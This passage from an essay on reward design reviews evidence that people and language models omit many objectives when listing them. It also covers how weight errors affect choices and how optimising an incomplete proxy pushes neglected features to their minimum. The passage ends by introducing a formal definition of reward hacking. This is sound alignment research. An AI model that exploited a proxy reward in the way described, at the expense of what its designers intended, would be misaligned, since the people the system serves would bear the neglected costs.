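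They found a similar pattern in a company. In 1995 Keeney began helping the disk-drive manufacturer Seagate set objectives for a new software business. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about customers, shareholders, society and other groups, and let the executives revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of the 39 (36%), and only one had named more than half. Only one had mentioned any objective concerning society. This is weaker evidence than having people tick their own objectives, because the managers approved the list as a group and nobody had to say which items they had personally missed.

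### Recognising a feature and listing them all

Dawes's evidence and these results are compatible because they concern different abilities. A doctor examining a biopsy has to recognise which of its properties are informative. The business students were also good at recognition, and picked out their missing objectives as soon as they saw them, but they could not list all their objectives from memory.

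Mistakes are also easier to correct in prediction, because researchers eventually learn the outcome. Regression can then give a useless variable a weight near zero, and researchers can treat large errors as a sign that something may be missing. Someone stating what they want has no outcome to check the list against. Dawes's admissions committee, for example, would score applicants on intelligence, past accomplishments and the ability to impress colleagues. All three are plausible cues, but the committee would have no way to learn from the method that it needed a fourth. Reward designers have the same problem, so the evidence on listing objectives bears more directly on premise 3 than the Hodgkin's study does.

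### Prompts that help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people omit objectives. When they asked students why they had missed objectives in choosing a poster, 49% gave answers that amounted to thinking too narrowly and 36% to thinking too little. The earlier data also suggested that people thought too narrowly. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and compared the number of objectives people had written in each with the number expected if omissions were random. In the first study, people wrote 2.6 objectives in their best-covered category, compared with an expected 1.8, and 0.6 in their worst, compared with an expected 1.4.

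They then gave 295 business students a second attempt at listing objectives for an internship. The students had written 6.4 on average the first time. The instructions for the second attempt varied:

| Instruction | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning that most people miss over half, and that the missing ones matter as much | 2.77 |
| Warning, plus a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
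| Warning, plus category names | 3.56 |
| Warning, plus a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| Warning, plus a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |

The warning alone led students to add five times as many objectives as a plain request to review the list did. Including category names with the warning raised the number only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. The students rated the new objectives as highly as their original ones.

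These are counts of lines written, though, and a longer list is not always more complete. In another experiment, 158 students received category names, sample objectives or neither on their first attempt. Students given category names listed 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for students without help, but both groups missed 7.9 objectives on the master list. Students given sample objectives missed 10.8, perhaps because the samples drew their attention to more objectives of the same kind. The best evidence for categories comes from 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic. When given category names on a second attempt, they added an average of 2.9 objectives that matched new items on the master list, an increase of about 30%. But this experiment had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from simply having a second attempt.

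### Lists written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model for a list of objectives. In 2025 Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, compared objectives from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that is now well out of date, with six sets that decision analysts had published for organisations and policymakers. They rated the completeness of the model's sets on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median was 2.75, even though most of the sets had 20 objectives. For evacuating large buildings, the model left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and for automated driving it left out speed and comfort. Adding a detailed description of a good set to the prompt barely helped. Still, Keeney, who had published the evacuation objectives, thought that both of the model's evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create".

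*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for rubrics, using 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in areas such as chat, coding and safety. Human experts wrote a rubric of a few yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Five automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of these criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. One request was for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this was impossible. The generated rubric required particular software libraries, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

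Newer models list much more. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four tasks in due diligence, the checking of documents before a business deal. With a single request, the model listed about 78% of the criteria in rubrics written by senior practitioners. Having it search the documents in several ways, such as going through each contract provision or following each company across files, raised this to about 87%. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the same way added at most 1.5. As with the business students, the gain came mostly from looking in new places.

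That coverage came from pools of 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, and someone still had to pick from them. Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidates automatically and kept the top 60, which covered only 35% of the experts' criteria. A different 60 from the same pool could have covered every expert criterion that the full pool covered. Their ranking favoured candidates that resembled many others, so the top 60 included many near-duplicates.

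A criterion can also name the right thing without measuring it properly. A finance rubric, for instance, may require the answer to give a company's debt ratio but not state the correct ratio. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with expert ones on three sets of financial research questions. The simpler generators named 47% to 95% of the experts' criteria but gave the expected value for only 13% to 46%. Qworld, one of these generators, named more of the experts' criteria than the paper's own system did on all three sets, yet its ranking of answers agreed least with the experts' ranking. The paper's system, which looks up and checks each expected value, stated the right one for 41% to 81% of the criteria.

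All these percentages are calculated as if an expert's list were complete, and the work on objectives gives reason to doubt that. Some of the generated criteria that match nothing on the list may be valid ones that the experts missed. This is more likely in *RubricBench* because two people wrote each rubric separately and a senior reviewer kept only what both agreed on. At Seagate, by contrast, Keeney kept everything that anyone had named, which is how the objective about society survived. Lee and colleagues had three analysts compare expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the generated ones overall. Recovery rates are therefore better read as measures of agreement with experts than of completeness.

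### What the omissions cost

Decision analysts have studied the harm done by incomplete lists of features since at least 1987, when F. Hutton Barron published an article on how missing attributes affect the selection of the best option. Rozeboom's formula gives the size of the loss in a simple case if we treat each missing feature as having a weight of zero. Suppose the true reward weights 12 features equally and a proxy leaves out a share q of them. The unevenness of the proxy's weights, v², is then q/(1 − q). The table shows the percentage of the variation in the true reward that the proxy fails to capture. For comparison, the proxy in the first row includes all 12 features and weights them equally, while the true weights are spread evenly from zero upwards.

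| Fault in the proxy | Features uncorrelated | Every pair correlates .3 | Every pair correlates .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, nothing missing | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 12 features missing | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 6 of 12 features missing | 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 9 of 12 features missing | 75% | 33% | 19% |

Even when the features are correlated, leaving out a quarter of them does exactly as much harm as ignoring the differences in their weights. Leaving out half, as people typically did with their own objectives, does two to three times as much harm.

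The loss also depends on how important the missing features are. If the features are uncorrelated, the loss is the missing features' share of the sum of squared weights. When half the features are missing, the loss is 50% if they are as important as the listed half, but 20% if each is half as important. Using the internship students' average ratings as weights, 6.8 for the omitted objectives and 7.4 for the listed ones, gives a loss of 46%, close to the figure for equal importance.

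The table may also understate the loss in the correlated cases, because it spreads the omissions evenly, while people tend to neglect whole categories. Suppose the six missing features correlate .5 with one another but not at all with the six on the list. The loss is then 50%, compared with 7% when all 12 correlate. The recommender from the first section would have this problem if its two omitted attributes, diversity and community well-being, were unrelated to ad revenue and engagement quality.

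Zhang and colleagues measured how much missing criteria reduce agreement with human preferences. They had language models use rubrics to choose the better of two answers, then compared the choices with those people preferred. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference 75.4% of the time when given two randomly chosen human criteria per request, and 85.3% of the time when given up to eight. With a full list of criteria it had generated itself, it agreed only 58% of the time.

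The same experiment gives a rough comparison with weight errors. Replacing the generated criteria with human ones raised accuracy by 27 points. In some of the 15% of choices that were still wrong, the model had the right criteria but gave them the wrong priority, such as by trading an essential requirement against a clearer explanation. Others were pairs on which people might reasonably disagree, so bad weighting accounts for less than 15 points. But the gap between features and weights may be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

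## Why weights matter more for choosing than for predicting

The evidence that crude weights work well comes from prediction, where a formula has to score every case. Psychologists who test an admissions formula, for example, count its errors on weak applicants as well as strong ones. With a reward function, the most important thing is which behaviour scores highest. This makes it more like a score sheet a buyer uses to choose a product than like a forecast, and premise 2 doesn't account for this difference.

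The psychologist Gary McClelland raised this objection in 1978, in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. He disputed the advice from Dawes and Corrigan, among others, to use equal weights for decisions, but he did not dispute the mathematics of equal weights.

### Good features compete among the best options

Someone choosing a car can rule out any car that is worse than another on at least one feature and better on none. The remaining cars form the Pareto frontier, where getting more of one good feature always means getting less of another.

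Two features can rise together across all the options but trade off among the ones that are hard to choose between. Test scores and grades rise together across all applicants to a graduate school, but a committee doesn't need a formula to prefer an applicant with a 700 test score and a 3.8 GPA to one with a 400 and a 2.5. The hard cases have high scores and low grades or the reverse, and among them the two features correlate negatively. Something similar probably holds for the recommender. A badly built feed may do poorly on both ad revenue and community well-being, so the two could rise together across all possible feeds, but among feeds that already use the screen well, increasing one reduces the other.

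To see how negative the correlations become, McClelland scaled two features from 0 to 1 and drew frontiers of the form

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

The exponent a sets the shape of the frontier. At a = 1 the frontier is a straight line, and each gain on one feature brings an equal loss on the other. At a = 2 it is a quarter circle. At a = 8 it bulges almost into the corner, and one option scores .92 on both features. In his simulations the features correlated −.93 on the quarter circle and still −.73 at a = 8. Quality and low cost correlated −.87 among eight real cars on their frontier, which is in the same range.

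The flat maximum disappears under such correlations. Suppose the true weights are .75 and .25. When the features are uncorrelated, equally weighted scores correlate .89 with the true scores and so explain 80% of their variance. On the quarter circle, they explain 12.4%. If the larger true weight exceeds .58, using that feature alone explains more of the variance there than weighting the two equally.

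With more than two features, the losses that offset a gain in one can be spread across several others, so the negative correlations are weaker. The average correlation among k features cannot fall below −1/(k − 1), which is −.14 for eight. But McClelland's simulated frontiers came close to that minimum whatever their shape, and equal weights on eight features could then explain as little as 3% of the variance. In a real example, a Massachusetts school board had six proposals for dividing a fixed budget among four subjects, and the amounts correlated −.33 on average, which is the minimum for four features.

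In an unpublished 1973 simulation, David Seaver separated the effect of the weights' order from the effect of their exact size. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) reports the results. Seaver scored 1,000 options on five features with true weights of 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1, then scored them again with other weights. He repeated the comparison on the 100 options that no other option dominated.

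| Weights used instead | Correlation with true scores, all 1,000 options | Correlation, 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 (right order, too even) | .97 | .96 |
| Equal | .75 | .51 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (order reversed) | .34 | −.16 |
| 1, 9, 25, 49, 81 (order reversed, steep) | .16 | −.27 |

Removing the dominated options barely hurt the performance of weights that were in the right order but far from the true values. It made equal weights perform much worse, and reversed weights, already a poor guide, became misleading.

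### How 12% of the variance can yield 90% of the value

Correlation is still the wrong measure for a choice, as McClelland pointed out about his own first result, because the chooser takes only one option and doesn't need accurate scores for the rest. McClelland therefore measured the share of attainable utility, which is the true value of the option that scores highest under the estimated weights, divided by the true value of the best option.

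On the quarter circle with true weights of .75 and .25, the best option scores .95 on the first feature and .32 on the second, for a true value of .79. A chooser who weights the features equally picks the option that scores .71 on both. Its true value is .71, about 90% of the maximum. A chooser who swaps the weights picks the option that scores .32 on the first feature and .95 on the second, which has a true value of .47, or 60% of the maximum.

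The same equal weights explain 12.4% of the variance but yield 90% of the utility, because the errors that make the correlation so low are at the ends of the frontier. The option (1, 0) has a true value of .75 and the option (0, 1) a true value of .25, but equal weights score both at .50. Someone using equal weights would pick neither of these options. They would pick the middle of the arc, where the true value is only a little below its peak.

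On a spherical frontier like this one, with any number of features, the share of utility kept equals the correlation that the two sets of weights would produce if the features were uncorrelated. The 90% here (89.4% before rounding) therefore matches the earlier correlation of .89. By Rozeboom's formula, equal weights then keep 1/√(1 + v²) of the attainable utility, where v measures how uneven the true weights are. If those weights are spread evenly from zero upwards, equal weights lose 13%, so the flat maximum applies to the value of the choice even where it fails for the scores.

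Scores that correlate highly with the true scores can also lead to a bad choice. Stillwell and Edwards give an example with randomly generated ratings of eight cars, four of which remain after the dominated ones are removed. The buyer's true weights are .4, .4, .1 and .1. Equal weights produce scores that correlate .90 with the true scores of the four cars, but they rank the wrong car first, and the buyer loses 17.3% of the attainable utility. The correlation is high because both sets of weights give two of the four cars low scores.

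Dawes defended correlation as a measure for choices, arguing that a school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants and that a correlation reflects ranks well. This defence is fair when the school admits a large part of its pool, because many rankings then matter. It is weaker for a single choice, and weaker still for training, which can concentrate a system's behaviour on whatever ranks highest.

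The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. The worst option on the quarter circle still has a true value of .25. If we measure the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst options, equal weights lose 15% instead of 10%, and reversed weights lose 58% instead of 40%.

### The shape of the trade-off

The quarter circle is an intermediate case. The table below gives the share of attainable utility for three of McClelland's frontiers, calculated with his formula and true weights of .75 and .25 for all three. The rank weights are two thirds and one third, based only on the order of the true weights.

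| Trade-off | Equal weights | Rank weights | All weight on the more important feature | Weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (a = 1.1) | 71% | over 99% | 100% | 33% |
| Moderate (a = 2) | 89% | 99% | 95% | 60% |
| Weak (a = 8) | 98% | over 99% | 80% | 92% |

When the trade-off between the two features is weak, some option is nearly as good as possible on both, and almost any weights will select it. Equal weights then keep at least 91.7% of the attainable value, whatever the true weights are. When the trade-off is severe, the best option lies near one end of the frontier, and the weights only have to favor the correct end. Equal weights favor neither end, so they can lose up to 46.7% of the attainable value, and they lose 11% even when the true weights are .6 and .4.

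Moderate trade-offs, which McClelland thought were the most common in practice, require the most accurate weights, but even rough estimates work well. If the true weight of a feature is .25, any estimate between .1 and .4 keeps at least 95% of the utility on the quarter circle. He concluded that losses are very small as long as the order of the weights is right. But the right order may not be enough. In the fourth column, where the trade-off is weak, putting all the weight on the more important feature loses a fifth of the utility, even though it does not contradict the true order. The chooser gives up a second good feature that it could have had by giving up very little of the first. Rank weights avoid this by leaving every feature with some weight.

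More features increase the possible losses. On a spherical frontier with eight features of which only one matters, equal weights keep 35%.

### Choosing a car in California

The Automobile Club of Southern California scored 24 cars on 11 features, with up to 20 points for fuel economy but only up to 3 for a small turning circle. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, rescored the same cars with other weights. The features conflicted in the expected ways. Cars with good fuel economy tended to have worse acceleration, more noise and less crash protection.

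The club's weights put a Volvo first with 68 points. Equal weights put a BMW first, which scored only 59 under the club's weights, so someone using equal weights would lose 13% of the attainable points. Weights of 11 for the most important feature, 10 for the next and so on down to 1 put the Volvo first again.

McClelland used this result as evidence that the losses are real, but equal weights put the BMW ahead of the Volvo by only 87 to 86, and one more point for the Volvo would have removed the loss. Newman also ranked the cars within three price classes. Among cars under $5,000, equal weights agreed with the club on a Datsun, while rank weights favoured an AMC Matador that had 53 of the club's points against the Datsun's 58, a loss of 9%. Neither method lost anything in the middle class, and in the top class equal weights again chose the BMW over the Volvo. Each method therefore went wrong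 once across the three classes. The example shows that weights can change a decision, but not that rank weights reliably lead to the right one.

### The Denver bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they considered more likely to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

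To resolve the dispute over which bullet to use, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate 80 bullets on the criteria they named: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The two risks turned out to be almost the same thing. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

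Dawes presented the story as a success for equal weights, and for the principle that the trick is to know which variables to look at and then how to add. But he noted that only eight bullets lay on the Pareto frontier and that any weights would have picked one of them.

McClelland reanalysed the case with two features, stopping effectiveness and a low risk of death, which correlated −.98. Only three bullets could win under a weighted sum. An option on the frontier can still lie in a dent between its neighbours, where at least one of them outscores it whatever the weights. On scales from 0 to 1, the three winners were as follows.

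| Weight on stopping effectiveness | Stopping effectiveness of the winner | Low risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Below .33 | 0 | 1 |
| .33 to .54 | .28 | .86 |
| Above .54 | 1 | 0 |

A person who uses equal weights chooses the middle bullet. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness is .7, that bullet has a utility of .45 and the best one has .70, so the person gets only 65% of the attainable utility. Using rank weights in the correct order would give at least 88%. A person who got the order wrong, using a weight of .6 when the true weight is .4, would get 64%.

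Dawes compares the chosen bullet with the old one, which was worse on every count and so could be rejected without any weights. Most of that gain came from agreeing on the features. McClelland compares the chosen bullet with the best one for a person with known weights. Someone who gave stopping effectiveness a weight below one half kept at least 86% of what they could have had, while someone who cared only about stopping effectiveness kept 28%. The seemingly neutral equal weights settled the dispute much closer to one side than to the other, because none of the available bullets was a real midpoint.

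### Testing rank weights

If the order of the weights carries most of the information, a designer could ask people only to rank the features and then derive the weights by one of several rules. For three features, rank-sum weights are proportional to 3, 2 and 1, which gives .50, .33 and .17. Rank-reciprocal weights are proportional to 1, ½ and ⅓, which gives .55, .27 and .18. Rank-order-centroid weights are the average of all possible sets of weights that follow the ranking, which gives .61, .28 and .11.

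Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*, explain why the order so often suffices. Take two options with three yes-or-no features, listed from most to least important: A has 1, 0, 1 and B has 0, 1, 1. Neither beats the other on every feature. But A's running totals are 1, 1, 2 and B's are 0, 1, 2, so A's total is never behind. An option's score can be rewritten in terms of its running totals T:

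(w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + w₃T₃

If the weights are in the right order, none of the three multipliers is negative, so A scores at least as high as B whatever the exact weights are. With many features, it is still fairly common for one option to lead all the others in this way, but rare for one to be at least as good as the others on every feature.

Stillwell and Edwards tried rank weights on real decisions. For seven plans to desegregate Los Angeles schools, scored on 144 measures, rank weights gave scores that correlated at least .98 with those from the school board's own weights. For equal weights, the correlation was at most .92. But all the methods ranked the same plan first, so using equal weights would not have changed the choice. Among 31 undominated cars from 1978, the correlation was .73 for equal weights and between .80 and .93 for rank weights. These correlations have the weakness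 already described, because they reflect every option and not just the chosen one.

Later simulations measured choices directly. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) introduced the usual design, which draws true weights and options at random and records a rule's hit rate, meaning how often it picks the option that is best under the true weights. In its simulations, all three rank rules did surprisingly well, and centroid weights were the most accurate. *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) summarises similar simulations, in which centroid weights had hit rates between 79% and 88%.

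A hit rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds when a problem is small. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) found that, with three features and three options, looking at the top feature alone gives a hit rate between 78% and 87%. Weights of about .81, .16 and .03 raised this to between 85% and 92%. On the other hand, a hit rate counts a choice as a miss even if it is almost as good as the best option.

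The ranges come from different assumptions about the true weights. The lower figures apply when the simulation draws each weight independently, and the higher ones when it divides a fixed total at random, which makes the weights more uneven. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, warn that such results depend heavily on that choice. For instance, centroid weights are by definition the average of the weights that the second method produces, so a simulation that uses this method favours them. However, when *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared surrogate weights with those that real decision-makers had given, centroid weights did relatively poorly, and a rule that blends rank-sum and rank-reciprocal weights matched most closely.

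People also make mistakes when they state weights, which could cancel the advantage of asking for exact ones. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated this by adding random error to the stated weights. Exact ratios led to better decisions than rankings when the error was small or moderate, and equally good ones when it was large. Both were substantially better than equal weights in every case. A more cautious reading of all these simulations is that it helps to have some information about the order of the weights, and that which formula turns it into numbers matters much less.

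### What remains of premise 2

When the options lie on a frontier, leaving out features does more harm, as do errors in the weights. *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice* (Fasolo, McClelland and Todd, 2005) describes simulations by Barron and colleagues of choosing a place to live among 15 American cities rated on nine features, such as climate and crime. Almost every city was undominated. When all nine features were equally important, choosers who ignored some of them lost a substantial part of the value. In Fasolo, McClelland and Todd's own simulations, with 21 options and six features, choosing by a single feature came within 10% of the best value, but only if the features did not conflict or if they differed greatly in importance.

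On the spherical frontier, leaving out a quarter of equally important features loses 13% of the attainable utility, exactly as much as using equal weights when the true weights are spread evenly from zero upwards. Leaving out half loses 29%. The earlier table for prediction had the same pattern, so moving from prediction to choice does not by itself make wrong weights a bigger problem than missing features. However, when choosing, we can no longer be sure that any positive weights will work well enough.

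Wrong signs do more damage than wrong proportions. With positive weights, the top option always lies on the frontier, so the chooser gets something in return for what they give up. With a negative weight on something they want, the top option can be worse than another on every feature. Suppose one feed scores .9 on engagement and .1 on well-being, and another scores 1 and .5. The second is better on both, but a reward that subtracts well-being from engagement gives the first .8 and the second .5. On the quarter circle, a wrong sign on the more important feature leaves 32% of the attainable utility, compared with 60% for reversed weights.

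Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form. The exact weights usually matter little if the designer has the signs right and the features in roughly the right order of importance. If the designer doesn't know the order, equal weights are a less safe fallback than Dawes's results suggest, especially when the trade-offs are severe or when, as in Denver, the people affected disagree about what matters more.

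All these losses are also limited, because the chooser picks from a fixed set of options and no feature can fall below its lowest value in that set. A system in training has no such set and can search for behaviour that no designer considered, so a feature that the reward neglects may keep falling.

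## What optimisation does to an omitted feature and to a wrong weight

How far optimisation lowers a neglected feature depends on the feature's minimum value and on whether anything in the reward limits the decline. Working this out also settles the first section's puzzle about zero weights. If omitting a feature is just the most extreme weight error, we need to know how much more harm it does than an ordinary one.

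### A bound on the regret

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum with weights w, and the proxy adds up the same features with weights v. Let A be the behaviour with the highest true reward and B the behaviour with the highest proxy reward. The regret is the true reward of A minus the true reward of B. Because B has the highest proxy reward, the proxy reward of A minus that of B is zero or negative, so subtracting it from the regret cannot make the total smaller. Therefore

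regret ≤ (w₁ − v₁)(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + (wₖ − vₖ)(fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))

A and B cannot differ on a feature by more than its range, which is the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. This gives

regret ≤ |w₁ − v₁| × range₁ + … + |wₖ − vₖ| × rangeₖ

An omitted feature has a proxy weight of zero, so it enters the bound like any other weight error and adds its true weight times its range. Halving the weight adds half as much as omitting the feature, doubling it adds the same amount, and reversing its sign adds twice as much.

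The actual loss can come very close to the bound. Suppose ad revenue and community well-being both have a true weight of one and range from 0 to 10, and the proxy leaves out well-being. One feed scores 0 on revenue and 10 on well-being, and the only alternative scores 0.1 on revenue and 0 on well-being. The alternative scores higher on the proxy, but its true reward is 9.9 lower, against a bound of 10.

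If a feature can fall without limit, however, the bound is infinite whether the feature's weight is slightly wrong or zero. To tell these two cases apart, we need to know how far an optimiser would push the feature.

### Equal losses in the recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent the limits on attention and screen space by requiring that the squares of the recommender's four attributes add up to at most 100. If no attribute can be negative, the best feed scores 5 on each, for a true reward of 20.

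Under this limit, an optimiser sets the attributes in proportion to their proxy weights. If ad revenue has a weight of 3 and the others have 1, the feed scores 8.7 on ad revenue and 2.9 on each of the others, for a total of 17.3. If the proxy weights three attributes correctly and leaves out community well-being, the feed scores 5.8 on each of the three and 0 on well-being, again for a total of 17.3. Tripling one weight and leaving out one attribute both lose 13% of the attainable reward.

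This is McClelland's spherical frontier with four features, so omitting features causes the same loss as in the previous section. The designer's actual proxy omits two of the four features and yields 14.1, a loss of 29%. A single inflated weight would have to reach about 6.5 to cause the same loss.

The bound is loose here. It allows a loss of 10 for the omitted attribute and 20 for the tripled weight, but the actual loss is 2.7 in both cases. The bound has to hold for every possible set of options, including very awkward ones, whereas this frontier is smooth and includes good compromises.

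### Diminishing returns

In the first version, the tenth unit of well-being is worth as much as the first. But for many things people value, the first units matter most. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) lists linear versus diminishing returns as one factor in whether it makes sense to optimise a proxy.

The recommender has diminishing returns if the true reward is the sum of the logarithms of the four attributes, because each doubling of an attribute then adds the same amount. To simplify the arithmetic, a budget of 100 units shared among the attributes replaces the limit on squares. The best feed gives each attribute 25 units. A percentage of the reward would mean little, because the zero point of a logarithmic reward is arbitrary. We can better measure the harm by the share of the budget that a designer with the true reward could give up and still match the feed chosen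 under the misaligned reward.

Suppose the proxy also uses logarithms but weights them 3:1:1:1. The optimiser divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so ad revenue gets 50 units and the other three get 16.7 each. This is as bad as losing 12% of the budget, close to the 13% in the first version.

Omission now causes a much larger loss. An optimiser that gets no reward for well-being cuts it to its floor, the lowest level it can reach. If the floor is 1 unit, the loss is 45% of the budget. If it is .01, the loss is 82%, and the loss approaches 100% as the floor approaches zero.

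The two faults differ because, under the proxy, one more unit of an attribute is worth its weight divided by its current amount. If the weight is wrong but positive, each unit becomes more valuable as the attribute shrinks, so the optimiser eventually stops cutting it. An omitted attribute has a weight of zero, so restoring it is worth nothing however little is left, and the optimiser cuts it to the floor.

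| Proxy weights | Loss, plain sum | Loss, diminishing returns (floor of .01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 : .5 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 13% | 12% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 : .1 | 11% | 27% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 : .01 | 13% | 58% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 : 0 | 13% | 82% |

A tiny weight therefore has nearly the same effect as omitting the feature. Once a weight is small, each further tenfold cut reduces the share of the budget that the feature keeps by a bit less than half. With a floor of 1, any weight below about .03 is no better than zero, because the optimiser reaches the floor either way. A designer who includes well-being but gives it only a token weight may cause most of the harm that omitting it would.

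The protection also depends on the form of the proxy. Suppose the designers list all four attributes but reward the plain amounts, weighted 3:1:1:1, although the true reward is logarithmic. A unit of ad revenue then always earns three times as much reward as a unit of anything else, so the optimiser puts 97 units into it and leaves the others at a floor of 1. This is as bad as losing 87% of the budget, nearly twice the loss from leaving out well-being with the same floor. Weights of 1.01:1:1:1 would produce the same feed. The fault is in the form of the reward, since the list of features is complete and no weight has the wrong sign.

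### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study omission in a more general model. The state of the world has several attributes, and the true reward rises with each. A constraint, which also rises with each attribute, limits which states are possible, and every attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The system changes the world gradually, by any route, until the proxy reaches its maximum.

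Their first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state could not have been final.

An attribute at its floor may still be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of true reward, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the true reward to that level or below if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of true reward, the set of possible states with at least that much true reward is compact. Loosely, compactness means that continually changing the world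 in one direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true reward is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a true reward of 6.64. If neither attribute can fall below zero, optimising the proxy gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, while the true reward falls to −5.7. The optimiser lowers beauty by ten units to raise happiness by 0.07 because the proxy omits beauty. With no floor, it would keep lowering beauty forever, for smaller and smaller gains in happiness.

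The recommender with diminishing returns works the same way. If we measure each attribute by the logarithm of its amount, the true reward becomes a plain sum and the budget becomes a constraint like Neth's. An attribute whose amount is close to zero then has a very negative value.

The original recommender does not meet all the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, although they present it as doing so. It meets the compactness condition, but the model's constraint must also rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does this only while the attributes are positive. A well-being score of −5 uses as much room as a score of 5. Lowering well-being below zero would therefore leave less room for ad revenue, so the optimiser stops at zero however low the floor is. The total ends at 14.1 with the designer's proxy, and no proxy that rewards at least one of the attributes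 can bring it below 10. The true reward does fall below its starting level in the paper's simulation, but there is a limit to how far it can fall.

The theorems compare an incomplete proxy with the true reward. They do not cover a complete proxy with the wrong weights, but the paper's own mathematics can be extended to that case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if three conditions are met:

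- the true reward and the constraint are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- the reward gained per unit of constraint used never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero;
- the constraint always rises at some minimum rate.

Multiplying each term of the reward by a positive number preserves all three conditions, so they also hold for a proxy with the right terms and the wrong positive weights. The best state under that proxy stays within a bounded region however low the floors are. For any given set of positive weights, the loss therefore has a limit that does not depend on the floors. The conditions that make the loss from omission unlimited thus limit the loss from wrong weights, provided the proxy has the right shape. The limit can still be high if one of the weights is very small.

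Neth has two objections to the second theorem. The first is that the theorem doesn't apply when the floors are fairly high. In the happiness example with floors at zero, someone who starts with 2 of each has a total of 4, and optimising happiness alone raises it to 4.25. The second is that compactness rules out any true reward with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

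Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. By the first theorem, optimising the proxy must then end in a worse state than today's. In the original recommender, a feed with no community well-being can score at most 17.3, so the condition holds for any starting feed that scores more than that. Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness and doesn't require unlimited losses. But it still describes the long run, and optimising a proxy can do a lot of good before it starts doing harm.

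Both papers also discuss remedies. If the system could hold every unlisted attribute constant, raising a suitable proxy would also raise the true reward, but the system would need a way to avoid disturbing things nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider designers who keep replacing the proxy, each time listing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of constraint. This improves the true reward over small steps if the system never wastes resources. Neth points out that it requires measuring every attribute at some point, even though attributes are usually left out because they are hard to measure. Neth's less demanding alternative is to stop when the true reward starts to fall, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an early-stopping method that provably avoids the fall.

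### When two rewards can never disagree

A stricter standard treats small weight errors as the same kind of fault as omissions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether raising the proxy could ever lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

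In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The values in the table are in that order.

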